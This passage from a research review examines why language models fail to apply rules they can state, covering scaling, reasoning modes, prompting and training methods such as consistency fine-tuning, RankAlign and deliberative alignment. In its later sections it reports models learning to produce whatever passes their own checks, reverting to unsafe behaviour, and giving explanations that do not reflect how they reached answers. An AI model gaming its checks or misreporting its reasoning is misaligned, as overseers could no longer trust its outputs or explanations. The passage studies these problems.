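The gap shrinks most clearly with model size in grammar. Chen and Jumelet compared Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on the seven languages with the most text on the web. Before post-training, the gap between the direct method and asking the model fell from 47.3 percentage points in the smallest model to 7.0 in the largest. A model that guesses when asked can have a gap of at most 50 points, so the smallest model was probably close to guessing.

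Post-training reduced the gap further, but not always by improving the answers. In the 27B model, the gap fell from 7.0 points to 3.8 only because the direct score, which is based on the model's sentence probabilities, fell from 98.6% to 95.2%. Accuracy when the model was asked about grammar stayed at about 91.5%.

Larger model size narrowed the gap less when the task was listing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* measures the gap as the F1 score for judging whether single words fit a rule minus the F1 score for listing all the words that fit it. For the Qwen2.5 models, the gap was 0.34 at 3B, 0.25 at 7B and 0.29 at both 14B and 72B. The larger models were better at listing, but also at judging. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap was wider in the 8B model (0.19) than in the 3B one (0.13).

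Qwen3-14B had a gap of 0.30, about the same as the older Qwen2.5-14B. Rewording the request for a list made the older model's gap vary between 0.19 and 0.30, so small differences between models mean little here.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, found a similar split on much longer tasks. They used 97 problems from a Chinese graduate contest in mathematical modeling. One problem, tracking maneuvering targets by radar, requires converting readings from several radars to common coordinates, choosing equations for the targets' motion, solving them in code and checking the results. They tested Qwen models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 (one reasoning-trained) and o4-mini. An automatic grader scored the reports out of 10 at seven stages, from identifying the problem to analyzing the results.

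All the models scored best in the first stages and worse in later ones. Between 7B and 72B, the Qwen models became better at identifying and formulating problems, with smaller gains at each step up in size. Their scores for solving the mathematical model, writing code and analyzing results stayed low and nearly flat. For the four models that Liu and colleagues compared most closely, average scores in those later stages were often around 5 or lower. Elsewhere they report scores of 2 to 3 for code and result analysis, perhaps because that range includes smaller models.

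The decline across stages is weaker evidence of a gap than the flat scores, which compare different models at the same stage. A mistake in an early assumption can make later work wrong, so scores would tend to fall even if a model were equally good at every stage. Solving equations is also harder than restating a problem. But even the flat scores may depend heavily on whether a model tests its work. The most common fault in the coding stage was code that could not run, which a person would usually discover by running it, and Liu and colleagues found that models seldom verified their solutions.

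Liu and colleagues describe the models' performance in the early stages as near-expert. Their experts graded the models' reports but wrote none themselves, so the scores don't show how the models would have placed among the contestants.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids most of the other differences between models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* does this for word lists and for test suites. The figures are again F1 for judging minus F1 for writing the list or suite:

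| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Word lists | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Test suites | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Test suites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

Reasoning nearly closed GPT-5.1's gap on word lists. It also improved Claude's test suites, which accepted 79% of correct programs, up from 49% without reasoning. GPT-5.1's suites showed no sign of improvement. Their acceptance rate fell from 39% to 32%, though the drop may be due to chance because this comparison used only 80 programming problems.

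The difference between the tasks makes sense because a model can check a list word by word, but it has no similarly short rule for checking a programming problem. More reasoning may even lead it to invent more requirements for the problem. Both models used a low reasoning setting, so a higher one might have helped GPT-5.1 more.

Even without reasoning, neither model consistently had the smaller gap. Claude's was smaller on word lists, but on lists of numbers its gap was 0.140 and GPT-5.1's was 0.041.

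On the grid puzzles of *PotARCin*, by contrast, thinking helped Claude Opus 4.6 about equally with stating a rule and applying it. Without a thinking budget, the share of public puzzles for which Claude wrote a correct program fell by 18.8 points, from 66.8% to 48.0%, and its average on the four application tasks fell by 17.1 points, from 82.4% to 65.3%. These averages give no reason to believe that thinking narrowed the gap. The share of puzzles on which Claude passed all five tasks also fell, from 37.6% to 21.8%, but that drop alone doesn't show a wider gap, because stating the rule became harder too.

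The differences between models are also hard to reduce to a single ranking. The last three columns here count only puzzles for which the model's program passed the demonstrations and the test grid:

| Model | Right output grid | Misclassifies a pair | Fails to generate a valid pair | Fails inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 6.6% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
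| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 2.8% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 16.6% | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 7.5% | 17.7% | 6.8% |

Kimi produced the fewest correct output grids but made the fewest mistakes in inversion. This comparison probably makes Kimi look better than it is, because Kimi wrote correct programs for fewer puzzles than the three leading models and so faced an easier selection. MiniMax wrote correct programs for even fewer puzzles and still did worst in all three columns. Every model did badly on the 50 new puzzles, passing all five tasks between 1% (MiniMax) and 8% (Claude) of the time.

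### Closing the gap or writing around it

Reasoning could help by making a model better at applying a rule, or only by giving it room to write out the steps. If it only gives the model room, the gap should return whenever the model has to answer immediately, as GPT-5.1's gap did on word lists.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, and the model has to add up the numbers for some of those words. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, their total is −18.

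The researchers measured the largest number of words each model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the ordinary models they tested managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

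On this task, writing out the steps gets the model past the gap, but the gap remains when it answers directly. V3 must have been able to add two numbers, but it couldn't add a short column of them without writing out the steps, which most people would also want to do. The distinction may not matter much in ordinary use, since a model that can write 2,000 correct steps is useful either way. It matters when a developer turns reasoning off to save time or money.

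The differences between reasoning-trained models are real, but they look larger than they are. Errors compound here as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, so with accuracy *p* per step, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* = 0.5, a model that is 99% accurate on each step can do about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can do about 693. By the same formula with *s* = 0.8, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's to about one in 2,000, so both would get a perfect score on a short test.

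Sinha and colleagues also gave models one word at a time and had them update a running total without reasoning. Larger models kept the total correct for longer. But Qwen3-32B, which made almost no mistakes on the first word, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without an error. Its errors also became more frequent as the task went on.

One cause was the model's own mistakes. The more earlier totals in the conversation the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the more errors models made later. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, appeared even in ordinary models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

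Self-conditioning might explain why mistakes accumulate in a long procedure, but it can't explain why reasoning-trained models made their first mistake so early in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, unless they had already made mistakes in their chains of thought.

### The newest models

Clearer rules don't guarantee that models will apply them the same way. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven inexpensive models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of companies' earnings calls with analysts. The models' rankings of the calls agreed well on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85. They agreed least (0.23) on a measure with an explicit rule: count the words that give specific information, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the length of the text. Much of this disagreement may come from mistakes in carrying out the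 rule, since it requires counting through thousands of words. Newer frontier models disagreed less but still differed substantially.

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models in the exam test by Kim and colleagues, also has the smallest gap in *HearsayBench*, a test of personal advice (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 400 messages written as if from people whose circumstances prevent them from doing what most advice assumes they can do. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She lives in Afghanistan, which bars girls over twelve from secondary school, but her message doesn't mention the ban. The model has to infer it and suggest something she can do.

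The design follows the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a right or a resource is worth only what a person can do with it. A legal right to leave an employer is no use to someone who can't safely leave. The researchers took the circumstances from reports by the United Nations and human rights groups. To check that the messages contained enough clues to the writer's situation, they showed 200 to people from the regions concerned, who recognized the situation in 94.5% of cases.

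Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored each model's advice from 1 to 5. "Comprehension" is how well the answer reflects the person's situation, and "capability" is whether the person could follow the recommendations. The safety score averages the risk of physical harm and of social harm, such as punishment by family or an employer, with higher scores for safer advice. These are 10 of the 15 models:

| Model | Comprehension | Capability | Drop | Safety |
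|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 26% | 2.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 5% | 3.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.07 | 3.02 | 26% | 2.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.09 | 3.60 | 12% | 2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 25% | 2.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 13% | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 23% | 3.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.97 | 1.97 | 34% | 2.04 |
| Llama | 2.59 | 1.62 | 37% | 2.07 |
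| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 28% | 1.91 |

Every model scored lower on capability than on comprehension, by 24% on average. The drop was 28% to 37% for the four weakest models. These percentages understate the contrast because the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. Subtracting 1 from every score before calculating the drop gives 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% for Llama.

The two Gemini Flash models are the best evidence that a gap can shrink from one version to the next. Their comprehension scores were nearly identical, but the newer model gave much more usable advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the judge, so it may have favored its own answers. However, its judgments closely matched those of a second judge, GPT-5.5, on a subset of the answers, and also matched those of people from the regions well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

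The drop may not measure a failure to use knowledge. Both scores come from the same piece of advice, and the researchers did not separately ask the models to describe the person's situation. A 4 for comprehension may also be easier to earn than a 4 for capability. In one of the published failures, a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, and models suggested that he communicate clearly with his father and practice mindfulness. They could have given that advice because they did not recognize his situation at all.

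Safety improved much less than capability. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.42 points higher than GPT-5.5 on capability but only about half a point higher on safety, and most of that gain was in physical safety. Claude Opus 4.8 gave more usable advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet its safety score was slightly lower. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that better advice is not reliably safer. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because the judge scored capability on constraints it could find in the message but scored safety on the full hidden background. A model could therefore lose safety points for not foreseeing a danger that the message gave no sign of.

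## Prompting and training models to use their own explanations

Prompts and training can get models to use more of the rules they can state, but the gains are uneven. Some methods make a model's answers and judgments agree more often without making the answers more accurate. In the simplest method, the model writes down the relevant rule before solving a problem.

### Stating the principle first

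*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes step-back prompting, in which a model first names the principle behind a question and then applies it. One of the paper's exam questions asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The model first only has to name the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, and then applies it to the original question. The pressure changes by a factor of 2/8, so it falls to a quarter.

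They tested the method on high-school physics and chemistry questions with three models of the time:

| Model | Subject | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
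| Llama 2 70B | Chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

For GPT-4, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt alone produced about nine-tenths of the improvement. The step-back prompts also had the advantage of a worked example, which the chain-of-thought prompts in the table lacked. With an example, chain of thought beat step-back prompting for Llama 2 in chemistry (68.1%). The best evidence for step-back prompting comes from Google's PaLM-2L, which did at least 5 points better with it than with either kind of chain-of-thought prompt.

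With step-back prompting, more than 90% of PaLM-2L's remaining errors in physics came after the first step, in which it states the relevant principle, and most were in reasoning or arithmetic. The method therefore works much like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's tumor experiment. It helps a model that would not otherwise state the right principle, but does little for one that states the principle and then misapplies it.

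### Principles, predictions and a conclusion

Singh tried a stricter version on the questions about two cafés, using a prompt that required an answer in three phases. The model first stated two or three general principles, using no numbers from the problem. It then made predictions about the problem, citing a principle for each. Finally, it combined the predictions into an answer without any new reasoning. For example, if the rival café moves to the center, the model might state the principle that closer rivals compete harder on price, then predict that both prices will fall.

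This raised the average score of the reasoning-trained GPT-5-mini by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. The harm is better established than the benefit. GPT-4.1-mini did worse on all eight questions, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. GPT-5-mini did better on six of the eight, and under the same assumption a result at least that good would happen about 14% of the time.

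Singh also writes that the prompt "fully closes" GPT-5-mini's gap between naming the right strategy and carrying it out. The two rates did become equal, but partly because the model named the right strategy less often:

| GPT-5-mini, 27 answers | No extra instructions | Three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right strategy | 10 (37.0%) | 7 (25.9%) |
| Carried it out correctly | 5 (18.5%) | 7 (25.9%) |
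| Showed a gap | 8 (29.6%) | 4 (14.8%) |

Four answers still had a gap, so the seven that named the strategy were not all the same ones as the seven that carried it out. If a gap means naming the right strategy but executing it wrongly, only three answers got both right, up from two.

Another of Singh's prompts had the model look for contradictions among its answers and revise them. Even fewer answers then showed a gap, only 7.4%. But the model named the right strategy in just 14.8% of its answers, and its average score on all eight questions fell by 0.76.

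The three-phase prompt also failed on the question of whether the trouble of walking grows with distance or with the square of distance, where GPT-5-mini most clearly reasoned well but reached a bad conclusion. The model's score on that question went from 4.2 to 4.1, even though the prompt required the conclusion to follow from the predictions.

Prompting a model to check its answers can make them worse on average. When Singh had the models list their assumptions, consider how they might be wrong and then decide whether to revise, GPT-4.1-mini's average fell by 0.57 and GPT-5-mini's by 1.47. The losses tended to be larger on questions the models had answered well, probably because checking led them to abandon correct answers.

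### Having a computer apply the rule

If a rule is exact, a model can write it as a program and have a computer apply it. This avoids the errors that accumulate when a model applies the rule itself, as in the double-letter lists and the Tower of Hanoi.

However, a computer will run a program exactly as written even if its rule is wrong. In *PotARCin*, nearly half of the programs that solved a new puzzle's demonstrations and test grid failed on further examples. Many concepts also can't be written as a short program. Nobody has an exact test for the sunk cost fallacy, and a program that chooses between China's old and new contract law still needs someone to work out from the case file when the relevant events happened. A model also has to use the program's result, and Gemma's choice of the green button shows that it may not.

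Harder programming tasks remain a bigger problem. In *From Execution to Capability*, Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, on SciCode. This benchmark has 80 scientific problems, which models solve by writing code for a series of smaller steps. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 7, even though the computer did all the calculating.

The researchers then gave the 9B model procedures that another model had written after comparing successful and failed attempts at some of the problems. These gave general advice on recurring mistakes, such as combining arrays with different shapes, and covered when a procedure applies, what to do and what to avoid. With the procedures in the prompt, the larger Qwen3.6-27B solved 17 problems instead of 12, but the 9B model still solved 7. The procedures were evidently useful, but the smaller model couldn't use them to write better programs.

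### Learning from solutions that follow a procedure

Dong and colleagues therefore used the larger model as a teacher. It read the procedures and wrote solutions, and the researchers trained the 9B model on the finished code. The 9B model never saw the procedures during training or testing. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the 9B model on solutions the teacher wrote without the procedures.

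| Problems solved | Before training | Trained without procedures | Trained with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 problems used in training | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 15 problems used in development | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 held-out problems | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All 80 | 7 (8.75%) | 11 (13.75%) | 16 (20.00%) |

The training data included correct solutions to some of the 35 problems in the first row, so part of the gain there may come from memorization. The researchers also used the 15 development problems to choose between procedures and between versions of the model. Only the held-out problems give a fair test, and the model solved one more of them with the procedures. On these problems, it also got slightly fewer of the smaller steps right after training (27.9%, down from 29.3%).

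This approach trains a model on the results of using an explanation, rather than making the model use the explanation itself. The model may learn good habits without being able to describe them. The trained model did worse when its prompt included the procedures again.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, keeps the explanation in the training data. It aims to teach a model to recall a written safety policy and reason from it. For example, a policy might allow a model to explain how a poison affects the body but not how to give it to someone undetected. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the first stage, in which a reasoning model receives a user's request with the relevant policies and writes a chain of thought and an answer. The same model or another one then learns from these examples, and reinforcement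 learning follows.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the method made models safer than earlier methods did. The survey also describes a study in which training on simple reasoning worked about as well, so the safety gain may not come from detailed reasoning about the policy.

A later version of the method uses a strong model to teach a weaker one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* reports that the teachers gave harmful answers to some training requests, though larger teachers did so less often. It also traces unsafe behavior in the trained models to the models they started from. If that is right, a model can learn to reason from a policy and still revert to its earlier behavior.

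### Training on answers that the model accepts

Other methods use the model's own judgments, so they need few or no correct answers from people. In Li and colleagues' consistency fine-tuning, the model answers questions and checks its answers, as in their consistency test. The researchers discard examples in which the answer and the check disagree, such as when the model answers 15 to 7 + 8 and then calls that false. They train the model on the remaining examples and repeat the process with the trained model.

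Agreement is a useful filter if a model's errors in answering and checking are fairly independent. On trivia, the answers that passed the filter were correct about 10 percentage points more often than the others. Training Alpaca-30B on unfiltered examples didn't improve its consistency.

The table shows what three rounds of filtered training did. The second and third rows are averages over all six tasks:

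| Alpaca-30B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 65.1% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Quality of answers | 63.9% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy of checks | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Planned arithmetic: consistency | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Planned arithmetic: correct answers | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |

The first round helped a lot. After that, consistency kept rising while the quality of the answers leveled off and then fell. In planned arithmetic, where the model must change one number in a sum such as 4×19 + 3×11 to make the total 52, most of the improvement disappeared in the third round. By then the model's checks almost always agreed with its answers, although more than half the answers were wrong.

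The wording of the check may explain the drop. The model had to say whether the new sum was correct, but not whether it had changed only one number. It could therefore approve 2×13 + 2×13 = 52, which is true but changes all four numbers. This would also explain why the model's accuracy at checking sums stayed around 96%. Li and colleagues don't discuss the drop, so this is a guess, but any training for agreement carries the same risk that the model will learn to produce whatever passes its own check.

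A weak model may have too few good judgments to learn from. When the researchers trained the smaller Alpaca-7B to rewrite text in a given style, its consistency rose from 61% to 82%, but the quality of its writing fell slightly.

### Training answers and judgments to rank alike

RankAlign, which Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's judgments to fit its answers. It takes pairs of possible answers and trains the model to give a higher probability of "yes" when judging the one it was more likely to generate. For example, it would push Gemma-2-2B towards accepting that olives are fruit. That correction is right, but if the model had been likely to generate a false answer, the same training would have taught it to accept it.

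The method made the two rankings agree more closely. For questions about what kind of thing something is, the correlation between them rose from 0.76 to 0.94, and the model became only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The training did much more harm on trivia. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the model became much less likely to generate correct answers. This harm isn't inevitable, since two Llama models kept most of their ability to generate correct answers after the same training.

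In July 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published FLORA, a method that uses a model's judgments to train its generation on tasks where it judges better than it generates. In one such task, the model had to rewrite a sentence about uncomfortable boots as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. It gave a higher probability to a short email with too few placeholders than to a correct one, but judged both emails correctly. FLORA trains the model to give a higher probability to the email it judges better.

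For each pair of answers, let *y⁺* be the one the model judges more likely to be correct and *y⁻* the other. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(*s*(*y⁺*) − *s*(*y⁻*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *s* is the log probability of generating an answer, corrected for how common that answer is. If *s* is 1 for the better answer and 3 for the worse one, the loss is about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to about 0.13. The full objective also trains the model on correct answers and correct judgments where the researchers have them. They leave out pairs in which a known label contradicts the model's judgment, which keeps the model from learning some of its own mistakes.

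On Python exercises, Gemma 4 31B's corrected score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 94% of the time, up from 73%. Ordinary training on labeled examples reached 84.5%, and RankAlign reached 87%. The model's judgments also became more accurate.

But the result depends on how the researchers corrected for common answers. The correction that worked best for Python subtracted an answer's log probability under a prompt asking for a wrong answer. On tasks like the email, it left Gemma 2 9B at 61%, well below the 78% it had scored before training. Subtracting the answer's log probability without any prompt raised the score to 85%. The researchers also measured only how models ranked answers written in advance, so they didn't show that models would give better answers of their own, which is what most users care about.

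### Rewarding reasoning that leads to good actions

Reinforcement learning can train a model to act on its reasoning by rewarding the results. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters write out their reasoning and then press a button in the gambling game. They rewarded the models with the button's payout and penalized them for not naming a valid button. Training made the models more likely to repeat reasoning and choices that had led to high payouts.

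After training, both models lost less by pressing bad buttons. The 2B model had tried about 40% of the ten buttons before training, and afterward it tried about 12 percentage points more. When the researchers added a bonus for pressing an untried button, it tried about 70% of them. In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, the 2B model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

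Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the knowing–doing gap. That is plausible, since the gap consisted mostly of failing to try new buttons. But they had measured the gap in the 27B model, which they did not train. The smaller models played better after training, but the results don't show whether they now act on what they calculate.

Written reasoning was important for this kind of training. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model using written reasoning. Written reasoning wasn't necessary for imitation, since the model trained on games played by the upper-confidence-bound rule played about as well as the rule, whether or not the examples included reasoning. A model can therefore learn to apply a rule well without stating it.

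*PaperGuide* trains small models to answer questions about scientific papers by first drafting a plan and then following it. It is meant for cases where a model recognizes that the answer is in another section but keeps repeating the same search. The 3B and 7B models improved by 5.5% and 3.2% on a score that combines accuracy with the number of steps, mostly because they took fewer steps. The reward for the plan depends on whether the final answer is correct and how confident the model was in the plan, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model followed the plan.

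### Whether the explanation produced the answer

All the methods that rely on written reasoning have a further problem, which is that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried the 1, but it had used a different method. If training rewards only the final answer, a model can learn to give better answers and better explanations with little connection between them.

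*Why2Speak* (2026) studied when an explanation forms in models that decide whether to intervene and state what type of intervention is needed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the type from a model's internal state, then looked at cases where the stated type was wrong. Before the untrained model started reasoning, the prediction matched the stated type in 26% of these cases and the correct type in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. After the reasoning, it matched the stated type in 40% and the correct type in 20%.

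The model therefore seems to have formed its explanation while writing it, rather than reporting one it already had. Such an explanation can still guide the answer that follows. The pattern was different in a model trained for accuracy, where the prediction matched the stated type 51% of the time both before and after the reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't always bring a model's actions closer to what it says. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models said they held with the values their responses expressed in 500 scenarios, both with and without deliberation before responding. Deliberating made only a small difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random choice scores about 0.3, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.42. Two small open models lost about 0.04 each, and only Gemini 3 Flash improved, from 0.48 to 0.50.

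A more direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the answer changes too. In Okcu and colleagues' model, the moves tended to change when the explanation did. The same test would help with a model trained on a safety policy. If the model refused the same requests after someone replaced the policy in its chain of thought with a different one, its refusals would not depend on the policy it cites.
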